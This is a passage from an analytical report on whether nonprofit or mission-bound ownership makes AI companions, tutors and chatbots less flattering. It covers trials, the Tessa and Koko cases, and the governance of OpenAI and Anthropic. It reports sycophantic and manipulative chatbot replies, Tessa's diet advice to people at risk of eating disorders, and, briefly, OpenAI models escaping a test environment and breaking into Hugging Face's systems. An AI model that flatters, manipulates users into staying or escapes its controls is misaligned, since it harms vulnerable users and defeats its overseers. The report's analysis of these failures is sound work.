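Random assignment avoids this problem. In a 21-day trial described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. An earlier trial, which lasted only a week, found that talking to a companion for 15 minutes a day reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube videos did, according to Claypool (2026), in *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the campaign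 group Public Citizen.

These trials tested modest use, not several hours a day. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues varied how flattering the chatbot was rather than how much people used it, so it doesn't show the effects of heavy use either.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a trial in which they asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for about a month. Whether people used its voice mode made no difference to how they fared, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. Those who chose to spend the most time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, saw other people less and were more dependent on it. This is the most widely quoted finding about heavy use, but the trial didn't randomly assign how much time people spent, so the extra time may have made them lonely or they may have spent it because they were already lonely.

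Zhang, Zhao and colleagues followed people for much longer, but their study is also correlational. Character.AI users who were using it more intensively after a year spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The researchers controlled for well-being at the start. The estimated effect of use through reduced in-person time is very small, with one standard deviation more use linked to well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower.

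The order of events is also unclear, because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at once. Someone who moved to a new city that year might have lost touch with friends first and turned to the app afterwards. Almost two-thirds of the original 1,182 participants did not answer the second survey, and they may have fared differently. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes earlier research in which people with fewer offline contacts were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for company, so at least some of the link probably exists because lonely people turn to chatbots.

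Small average effects can hide severe harm to a few people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Many of them might have become ill without a chatbot. But even if ChatGPT caused all of these cases, a trial with 183 participants would probably not include any.

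## AI tutors and care agents run by nonprofits or bought by governments

A nonprofit that runs an AI service still has to cover its costs and persuade donors, schools or governments that the service is worth funding, even though it has no investors to satisfy.

### Khanmigo and the students who ignored it

The nonprofit Khan Academy launched its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 2023. OpenAI had approached Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, in the summer of 2022 and given the organization early access to GPT-4. Khan predicted that AI would bring perhaps the biggest positive change education had ever seen. Three years after the launch, he called Khanmigo "a non-event" for many students, according to WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*.

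Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that Khanmigo has had more than 108 million interactions since its launch, but that only about 15% of students with access engage with it.

The best evidence on how students use Khanmigo comes from *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school. Students in those grades who were behind in maths practised on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo one click away, during remedial sessions they already had to attend. Students in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the schools included other maths software. Khan Academy supplied usage data but did not design or run the trial.

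In the second year, the researchers had complete records of 563 students' messages to Khanmigo. Of these students, 96% tried it at least once, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most of the messages were brief.

| Kind of message | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39% | "6 x 8" |
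| Click on a suggested prompt | 24% | "Help me check my answer." |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 15% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Little effort | 13% | "idk" |
| Off the subject | 9% | "say a joke" |

Khanmigo teaches by asking questions, so students' short answers are hard to interpret. A student who types "6 x 8" may be working properly or doing the minimum.

Students in the chosen grades learned slightly more maths than the others, by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year. The estimate was close to zero in the first year and 0.084 in the second, when students practised more, though the difference between the years could be due to chance.

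The exercises probably produced most of the gain. Oreopoulos and Low cite earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo, which found average gains of about 0.0047 standard deviations per hour of practice, and 0.0086 in the classes that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. Students in the trial practised for an average of 10.8 hours in the second year. At those rates, they would have gained between 0.05 and 0.09 standard deviations without AI, and their actual gain falls within that range. The trial can't rule out a contribution from Khanmigo, because students received the exercises and the tutor together.

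Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers a larger figure of 0.14. He describes it as the gain among students who stayed in the remedial programme for the whole second year, but Oreopoulos and Low calculated it by dividing the second-year gain for all students by the share of the time that students were in the programme, about 61%. This assumes that students got no benefit from the programme after leaving it, so 0.14 is too high if any of the benefit lasted. Oreopoulos and Low did not compare only the students who stayed, because students left when their maths improved and the comparison would have excluded them.

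Another reason for caution is that the maths test used in the trial also determines which exercises Khan Academy gives each student, so the practice may have suited that test unusually well. The researchers plan to add results from Tennessee's state test, which isn't used to choose exercises.

### Why students stayed away

Khan Academy's chief learning officer, Kristen DiCerbo, told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that "students aren't great at asking questions well." In the same article, a geometry teacher in Indiana gave another explanation, that her students found Khanmigo frustrating because it sometimes made mistakes and would not give them the answer. She no longer uses it in class.

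Withholding answers probably reduces use, but it can prevent harm to learning. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems, then did worse in exams taken without it. A version that gave only guidance avoided this harm. A provider that judged its tutor by students' ratings might well choose the unrestricted version.

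Khan Academy's mission may explain why it chose the second option, but companies can make the same choice. In five British secondary schools, Google DeepMind and the learning platform Eedi tested a model trained for teaching, with a human tutor checking each message before it was sent. Students who used it did at least as well as those taught by human tutors alone.

During the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made its tutor, Khanmigo, more visible. From 29 January 2026, it opened automatically soon after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to it.

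Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo more thoroughly. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan denies that AI tutoring has failed and says the first version relied too much on students to recognise when they needed help. The new version prompts them to explain how they reached an answer.

An experiment in the same Tennessee district gives this approach some support. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, built AI help into maths exercises that students had to get right before moving on. Chalkbeat reports that the chatbot appeared without students asking for it, and that students who had it worked more slowly but more accurately. They also did slightly better on a quiz without AI a week later, though the evidence for this lasting gain is weak.

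UPchieve, a nonprofit that offers free online tutoring to students from lower-income communities, let students choose between a human tutor and an AI one. Only 20% chose the AI, and they rarely went back to it, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. UPchieve had made its AI tutor "overwhelmingly positive", and its founder, Aly Murray, says students disliked this. When a tutor, human or AI, was much more cheerful than the student, the student's mood tended to get worse during the session.

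Many people in the experiments on flattery preferred a chatbot that took their side, but someone stuck on an equation may want help more than praise. UPchieve's students had also signed up to a service known for its human tutors, so they may have been harder to please with a chatbot than other students. UPchieve now uses AI to summarise human tutoring sessions for teachers. It could drop its AI tutor fairly easily because its main service did not depend on it.

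Users may also place more trust in a service they enjoy less. SameSame Collective, a nonprofit that advises queer young people over WhatsApp, asked users to compare its simple automated chat with ChatGPT and Meta's AI. They preferred using the commercial products but rated SameSame's chat more trustworthy and more relevant to where they lived. Hansmann would expect this higher trust if users saw nonprofit status as a reason for it, but the local advice could explain it just as well.

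### Why schools and funders ask for usage figures

School districts that buy an AI tutor, and donors who pay for free access to one, can count log-ins within a week but may wait months for test scores. Both therefore have good reason to ask for usage figures, even though neither earns anything from students' time. Grant agreements are seldom public, so it is hard to tell how often a nonprofit's funding depends on meeting a usage target.

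Low use can keep AI tutors from helping students. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools. Nearly half of the children who were meant to use it on their own never did, even though they had time set aside for it. The rest averaged two to five minutes a week. The target was two 30-minute sessions a week, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026). Other children, who had a helper beside them for encouragement, used the tutor for one to four minutes more each week, but their reading did not improve.

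Usage also affects how well a product appears to work. Oreopoulos and Low mention what the writer Laurence Holt calls the "5 percent problem", in which the best results for educational software come from the few students who use it a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 students in 100 use a program as recommended and gain 0.30 standard deviations, while the other 95 barely open it and gain nothing. A study of only the five heavy users would show a gain of 0.30, but the average across all 100 students the district paid for is 0.015. Even the 0.30 may overstate the program's effect, because the five could be keen students who would have improved anyway.

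In the critical essay *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, Meyer says the measured effect in Khan Academy's own research shrank to almost nothing when the nonprofit began counting students who had used its product much less.

More use is a sensible goal while students are below the amount that seems to help, provided they spend the extra time learning. Khan Academy recommends about 30 minutes a week, and the students in Tennessee averaged roughly that. Each extra skill a student mastered per week was associated with a score 0.015 standard deviations higher. Once the researchers accounted for mastered skills, neither extra minutes nor extra chats with Khanmigo were associated with higher scores. These are correlations, because students chose how hard to work.

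A district could set a target for skills mastered rather than for minutes or messages, since a message count would include jokes. Khan Academy is studying whether students can solve the next problem on their own after getting help, which it calls "next-item correctness".

### How an eating-disorder charity's chatbot came to give diet advice

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, helped pay for a chatbot called Tessa. University researchers designed Tessa to lead women at risk of an eating disorder through a prevention course. The company X2AI, later known as Cass, supplied the software and ran it for NEDA free of charge.

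Tessa's first version mostly gave replies that the researchers had written in advance, but even these could flatter users. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports that when Tessa asked people to list things they liked about themselves, one person wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user said they had felt best about their body when they were underweight and could see their bones, and Tessa praised that too.

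Tessa gave misplaced praise because the researchers had wanted to encourage people and had not foreseen every reply. Nobody had trained it on users' approval or hoped to profit from the praise. Seven of the researchers found the problem by reading the transcripts each month. Over six months they checked more than 150,000 messages in at most 60 hours, then replaced most of the praise with neutral statements. In the last 26,305 user comments they reviewed, they found only a few minor errors. Tessa also worked in a randomised trial, according to *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*.

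In 2022 Cass added a feature that let Tessa generate new answers. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, says NEDA's contract covered this change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says that nobody told the charity about it and that the charity would have refused. Both accounts are in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

NEDA had some warning in October 2022, when the head of another eating-disorder charity sent it screenshots in which Tessa told her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. The advice soon disappeared, but the parties still disagree about who wrote it. Rauws says the new feature gave another unsuitable answer in early 2023 and that NEDA reported it to Cass. Thompson says she does not know which incident he means.

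In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the service, which had run for more than 20 years, and begin moving to the chatbot Tessa and other automated help. CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* reports that the decision followed a vote by helpline staff to form a union. NEDA later said that it had decided separately on the helpline and the chatbot, and that Tessa was never meant to replace human contact.

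Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder since childhood, then tried Tessa. It advised her to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned, and suggested where to buy calipers to measure her body fat. She posted about it online and sent NEDA screenshots. NEDA took the chatbot down within 24 hours. NEDA at first blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot, according to TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*.

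The ban on paying out profits could not have prevented this, because NEDA did not know what its supplier had done. Like a family choosing a nursing home, the charity relied on a company for something it did not check closely enough. It had also not paid for the service, which may have left it with little influence over changes. If someone had read the transcripts every month, as in the original research, they would probably have found the diet advice sooner.

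A rule against generated answers would have helped only partly, because people can write harmful answers too. Tessa's reply about "great qualities" came from a fixed script, although *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* cites it as evidence that Tessa was never truly rule-based. The paper bases its argument on Tessa's use of an AI system to judge the tone of users' messages.

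### Koko's AI messages and Crisis Text Line's data

Koko is a nonprofit service on which people ask one another for emotional support. In late 2022 it let people use GPT-3 to draft their replies, which they could then edit, send or reject. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, told Gizmodo that the 30,000 messages written this way got an overwhelmingly positive response, but Koko stopped the test after a few days because the exchanges "felt kind of sterile".

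Koko's decision was almost the opposite of OpenAI's decision to release the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. But Koko had less to lose, because its users could keep writing to each other without AI.

Koko's staff had judged the quality of the messages themselves, but outsiders raised the question of consent. Public criticism began only in January 2023, when Morris described the test on Twitter and wrote that about 4,000 people had received support. Many readers thought Koko had experimented on people in distress without their consent. Morris told Gizmodo that Koko had explained the feature when people joined and had labelled the messages as written with a bot, but critics still doubted that users had understood this.

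Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose volunteers answer text messages from people in crisis, some of them suicidal. It needed money, and its chief executive proposed a for-profit company, Loris, that would build customer-service software using what the hotline had learned from its conversations. The hotline shared conversation data with Loris after removing details that could identify people.

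The hotline's board worried about long-term funding, according to Mashable. The hotline's income was $2.6 million in 2017, when the board considered the plan, and $49 million by 2020. A nonprofit may own a stake in a company, so Loris could in theory serve the hotline's mission, though people who had texted for help might have been horrified to learn of the arrangement.

The board had relevant expertise. The technology researcher danah boyd, a founding member, had spent her career working on ethics and privacy. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), she wrote that the news would have outraged her too if she had not known the details. Knowing an organisation's good intentions may make it harder to see how a decision will look to the people it affects.

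Politico reported on the arrangement on 28 January 2022. The privacy group EPIC (2022), which had previously supported the hotline's work on privacy, said that using such messages for commercial research "crosses an ethical line" however carefully the hotline removed personal details. On 31 January, the hotline announced that it had ended the agreement (Becker's Hospital Review, *Suicide hotline ends data sharing with own for-profit after ethics concerns*). It asked Loris to delete the data and said the company had not accessed any since the start of 2020.

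NEDA and Crisis Text Line both acted within days once their problems became public. A charity that depends on donations and volunteers has a strong reason to protect its reputation, but that reason leads it to fix a problem only if outsiders find out. A user can take a screenshot of a bad reply, but people who texted Crisis Text Line couldn't see where their messages went afterwards.

### When a government pays a company

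Governments often buy AI care agents from companies. The company that owns the agent wants to keep the contract, while the government paying for it wants its residents to be safe and less lonely, and wants voters to see that it spent their money well.

New York State's Office for the Aging has given ElliQ, a talking tabletop device made by the for-profit company Intuition Robotics, to more than 800 older people. In August 2023 the agency announced that the programme had led to a 95% reduction in loneliness. It also said people used ElliQ more than 30 times a day, six days a week, and that over three-quarters of these interactions concerned their social, physical or mental well-being.

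The programme had no comparison group, so the loneliness figure can't show whether ElliQ made a difference. The agency was also reporting on its own programme, with usage data from the maker's system. A payer that has publicly backed a product has some reason to look for favourable results.

The agency presented 30 interactions a day as a success, and for a lonely person with few visitors it may be. But a company could raise the number by making the device start more conversations, and the agency would see the same increase whether or not people welcomed them.

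How much the company gains from extra use depends on the contract. If a county pays a flat monthly fee for each device it has placed, the company earns the same however often someone uses the device, but it loses the fee when a person sends the device back. If the county pays only for devices used in the past week, the company has a reason to prompt people who have lost interest. Paying for fewer missed medication doses would be closer to what the county wants, but someone would have to count the doses, and the company might prefer customers who rarely forget them. A nonprofit supplier would face the same incentives under each contract, as nonprofit hospices do under Medicare's daily rate.

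Local governments use CareCall, a service from the Korean internet company Naver, to telephone people who live alone. A language model asks how they are eating, sleeping and feeling, and human operators monitor the calls for signs that someone needs help. The operators therefore know some of what is said, which families of people who use companion apps usually do not.

In 2023, researchers from the University of California, Irvine and Naver studied the service by observing focus groups and conducting interviews. The 34 participants included users, operators and developers. The researchers found that CareCall eased loneliness and reduced the workload of public health staff, but that a model that talks freely was hard to adapt to the needs of a public health service. In 2024, they examined 1,252 call records and interviewed nine users to study the effects of letting CareCall remember earlier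 calls. People told it more about their health and found it more familiar, but some worried about privacy.

Naver employees helped carry out both studies. The researchers reported problems as well as benefits, so they were not simply advertising the product. But interviews can't show whether the calls prevented illness, or whether a weekly call from a person would have done more good. A local government could find out by introducing the service in some districts before others and having researchers who work for neither the government nor the supplier compare hospital admissions.

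### How close any of this comes to comparing owners

None of these cases compares a nonprofit with a company that offers the same service to the same people. The Tennessee trial comes closest, because many students in its comparison grades used commercial maths software such as Waggle and IXL. The students who used Khan Academy learned slightly more. But some comparison classes had only worksheets and teaching, and at least one of the programs used in the comparison grades, Zearn, also comes from a nonprofit. Khan Academy's exercises were also matched to each student's test results, which could explain its advantage regardless of ownership.

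The failures also don't show how often nonprofits go wrong. Tessa made the news because a charity for people with eating disorders had given out diet tips, whereas a diet company's chatbot could give the same tips to thousands of people without making the news.

Khan Academy has been unusually open about its disappointing results. It gave outside researchers its message records, and its founder said publicly that most students had ignored his product. A company trying to raise money from investors would have more reason to withhold such results. Still, OpenAI published a detailed account of its mistakes with GPT-4o, and Khan chose the most favorable number from the trial.

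A school district could run a fairer comparison by randomly assigning some grades to tutors from nonprofits and others to tutors from companies, with the same practice time, the same rule against giving answers, and a final exam that no provider is involved in. It would need several tutors of each kind, since a trial with one of each would show only which of the two products was better.

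## Companies bound to a public mission: OpenAI and Anthropic

The nonprofit services described so far are tiny next to OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic are mission-bound companies. Both have investors who hope for large returns, but both have given people other than those investors power over who sits on the board. The people with this power could in principle insist on a chatbot that flatters less, even if users came back less often, but the law gives them only indirect influence over most such decisions.

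### How a nonprofit controls OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a company to raise money from investors. The nonprofit controlled the company and would receive any profit above a cap on investors' returns.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would instead do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, so OpenAI had to satisfy both. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI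 recapitalization* (2025). Under pressure from the two offices, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

OpenAI's restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new public benefit corporation, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

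The Foundation controls the company through separate Class N shares, which let it appoint and remove every director. As Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, the Foundation could therefore sell its whole 26% stake and still choose the board. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the original plan. If votes follow the original stakes, removing a director the Foundation wanted to keep would take about 90% of the other shareholders' votes.

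OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires its directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. On everything else, they follow the ordinary rule for public benefit corporations and balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or stop its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI also promised to keep working to reduce risks to teenagers and to publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission.

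### How a trust and seven founders control Anthropic

Anthropic has always been a for-profit company. Its legal purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In October 2026 it applied to sell shares to the public, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out how it would work as a listed company. It would have five kinds of share, which *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes in more detail.

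| Class | Main holders | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | Almost none |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% on most matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

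(Anthropic's Class N shares have almost no votes, whereas OpenAI's Class N shares control the board.)

Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares. Based on Lichtenberg's figures, they together own roughly a tenth of the company, and they have pledged to give away most of that stake. They would still cast just over half the votes. Their special share lapses if fewer than three of them remain involved for 90 days.

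The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. In October 2026, one seat was empty and people with backgrounds in global health, national security, economics and physics held the others. The trustees choose most of the directors but have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026).

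Others can also overrule the Trust. In June 2026, Harvard law professor Jesse Fried said that a large enough majority of investors could abolish it and remove the directors it had appointed. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that Fried saw this as an advantage, because trustees who can lose their positions will avoid extreme decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust under the terms filed in October. Ordinary investors would have much less say, since the founders can normally outvote them.

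### Control without a ban on payouts

Hansmann's argument for nonprofits depends on the ban on paying out profits, and neither company has such a ban. OpenAI's old profit caps were the closest thing to a ban, but the restructuring removed them. Investors in both companies can now receive unlimited returns. An executive who owns shares benefits from higher profits, just as the for-profit founder does in Glaeser and Shleifer's model.

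The ban still covers the OpenAI Foundation, which has to use the proceeds of its stake for its charitable mission. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit. These arrangements determine where some of the money goes, but they don't make it less attractive to the people who run the companies.

They may even make it more attractive. The Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. If a less flattering chatbot lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion that it could have spent on medical research. The Foundation will also receive extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would make OpenAI worth roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution. The prospect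 of extra shares also gives the Foundation a reason to want more users.

Anthropic's Trust has no financial stake in the company, and its trustees would not earn more if people used Claude more often. This makes the Trust more like the disinterested manager in Hansmann's theory than the OpenAI Foundation is. But the Trust has less power over Anthropic than the Foundation has over OpenAI.

### Who could insist on less flattery?

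Suppose a developer's researchers build a version of its chatbot that flatters people half as often, but 2% fewer users come back each week. In a test, users like the old version slightly better.

Executives at either company could release the new version without asking anyone else. They could also shelve it, and the directors might never hear of it. If the directors did find out, they could order its release. An ordinary company's directors could do the same, since they are allowed to decide that a good reputation is worth more than a few visits. Public benefit status makes releasing it easier to defend but doesn't require it.

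OpenAI's safety rule goes further if flattery counts as a safety issue, because the directors would then have to ignore the lost revenue and the Foundation's safety committee could stop OpenAI from releasing the flattering version. OpenAI added emotional reliance on ChatGPT to its standard safety tests in October 2025 and promised California to reduce risks to teenagers, which supports this reading. But its framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release focuses on biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI research. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the committee could act against flattery.

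| | OpenAI, if flattery is a safety issue | OpenAI, if it is not | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order the change | Executives, the company's board or the safety committee | Executives or the board | Executives or the board |
| Who can block it | Executives or the board, unless the committee insists | Executives or the board | Executives or the board |
| Whether directors may consider lost revenue | No | Yes | Yes |
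| Who can replace the directors | The Foundation, or to a limited extent shareholders | The same | The Trust for most seats, normally the founders for the rest |
| Who can sue if nobody makes the change | Attorneys general and large shareholders | Large shareholders, and attorneys general if the Foundation neglects its duties | Large shareholders |

The right to sue may not help much. Only large shareholders can enforce the duty to balance interests, so the Foundation could sue OpenAI, but Anthropic's Trust probably could not sue Anthropic because it holds a single share with no economic rights. A stock exchange listing lowers the ownership threshold, so many more investors could then sue. But Delaware courts generally accept informed decisions by directors without conflicts of interest, so a lawsuit over one version of a chatbot would probably fail.

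The California attorney general could go to court in San Francisco if OpenAI broke its agreement. To win a case about flattery, the office would need to show that flattery falls under the safety rule or that the Foundation's directors had betrayed their mission. Users can't enforce either company's mission. A claim for damages comes only after the harm and doesn't require the company to change its model.

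### Does the mission win when it costs money?

The most direct assessment is *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report by the legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque (2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, published it that November. The report compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google's parent company, Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. Lévesque concludes that despite their different structures, all three follow the market and resolve any tension in favour of their financial interests.

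Lévesque attributes this to the enormous cost of building and running AI systems. A company that must keep raising money has to please investors, even if they can't outvote its founders. OpenAI's history fits this account well. The company gave up its profit caps as its need for capital grew, and Fried told Gioino that nobody would have chosen its present structure from scratch.

Anthropic's position is less clear. It made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Anthropic is expected to ask investors for patience as it spends billions. But Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand and had brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. It could easily afford to lose 2% of its return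 visits. It has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, though, which will be much harder to pay for if investors lose confidence in its growth.

*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that AI companies have protected themselves against shareholders, but that other groups may threaten their missions more. For example, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, almost all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back. The directors who had wanted more caution lost their seats.

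Fried and his co-author, Idan Reiter, compare this episode with one at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board refused to renew a licence to sell its ice cream in Israel. Unilever overrode the decision the next year and gave the licensee permanent rights. Fried and Reiter think guardians of a mission at AI companies may also bring about the opposite of what they want. But both boards had made dramatic decisions that angered powerful people. A board that only asked for less flattery would cost investors far less and would probably meet less resistance.

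The regulators are more optimistic than Lévesque. Delaware's attorney general said that OpenAI's commitments would ensure that its safety mission comes first, and California's attorney general likewise promised in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that "safety will be prioritized".

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published a year later, disagrees. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The agreement required one director besides the chair of the safety committee to serve only the Foundation, and OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026. The *Report Card* calls this last-minute, which seems harsh for an appointment made about six weeks before the deadline. Its main objection,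 that the same nine people have to promote the company's growth in one role and restrain it in the other, is stronger. Yearly training on their duties is unlikely to remove that conflict.

The *Report Card* also lists business deals between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders have personal stakes, including a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. Ellman warned that such deals could be a way around the ban on payouts. A director's stake in a supplier doesn't prove that the price was unfair, but outsiders can't easily check.

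The best evidence against Lévesque's conclusion is court testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. He said that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its questions had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. Delays cost money, so the company does not always put its finances first. But Kolter did not explain what the committee was worried about, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff.

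A committee of part-time directors can act only on what the company tells it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about these earlier warning signs. If it did not, it would be even less likely to hear that executives had decided not to release a slightly less flattering version of ChatGPT.

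Anthropic has not yet faced a comparable public test of its Trust. Experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

### Opposite choices on advertising

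The two companies have made opposite decisions about adverts. Before introducing them to ChatGPT in February 2026, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that adverts would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that the company would not optimise for time spent in the app. OpenAI could keep the second promise and still try to bring people back every day, and three months earlier it had set itself a target for more daily users.

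The same month, Anthropic announced in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude would remain free of adverts. It argued that advertising would give it a reason to increase the time people spend with Claude, even though the most useful conversation might be short. Anthropic did not rule out changing this policy, but said it would explain its reasons if it did.

Altman defended ChatGPT's adverts as a way to serve people who can't afford a subscription. A chatbot with no adverts may be better for its users and still leave poorer people with a worse service. Cho and Zhu found a similar trade-off between quality and access in nursing homes.

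A simple explanation for the companies' different approaches to advertising is that they have different customers. Anthropic relies heavily on contracts with businesses, so it gives up less revenue by turning advertising down. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users who pay nothing. Legal form can't explain the difference, because each company is a public benefit corporation with a body that oversees its mission. OpenAI's agreement with California didn't require the Foundation's consent to adverts, and Anthropic's trustees don't set its strategy.

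### Which developers' models flatter least?

*DarkBench* (Kran et al., 2025), an early comparison, tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral with 660 prompts. Other AI models judged whether each reply contained a manipulative pattern, such as sycophancy or "user retention", which covered attempts to make the user feel that the chatbot was a friend.

Sycophancy was the least common pattern, at 13% of replies on average. User retention was much more common, and one of Meta's models, Llama 3 70B, showed it in 97% of the relevant tests. Anthropic's models had the lowest overall rates of manipulation, but the contrast with Meta is weaker evidence in favour of mission-bound companies than it appears. Meta let anyone download Llama 3 and earned nothing when people kept talking to their own copies, so the model's friendliness may have come from its training data rather than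 a plan to keep users. All of these models are now old.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Sycophancy could differ more between two models from the same company than between the companies. Anthropic reported at least some sycophancy in every model it examined from either company except OpenAI's o3. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 were among the models that most encouraged simulated users who seemed to have delusions.

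More recent results show no clear advantage for any type of owner. Conlon and Schwardmann found one-sided advice in every company's models. In two of the tests by Yang and colleagues, OLMo 3, from the nonprofit Allen Institute, scored higher for flattery than Hugging Face's SmolLM3.

Levels of sycophancy can also change quickly under the same owner. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported cutting it by half or more from one model to a later one, and neither reduction depended on a new legal structure. The companies used different tests, so their results can't be compared with each other.

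Including government-backed developers would broaden the comparison. Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the Apertus model in 2025 with the national supercomputing centre. Researchers could give Apertus, OLMo and commercial models the same prompts. If Apertus or OLMo scored low on user retention, however, it would be hard to tell whether ownership was the reason. Neither model has to support a large subscription business, so their developers have less to gain from keeping people in a conversation.

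### Why there are too few developers to compare

*DarkBench* covered five companies, two of which, OpenAI and Anthropic, were bound to a public mission. Even if those two had taken the top two places, the result would have been weak evidence that ownership matters. Five companies form ten possible pairs, so if ownership made no difference, the two would still take the top places one time in ten. Researchers usually want that probability to be below one in twenty.

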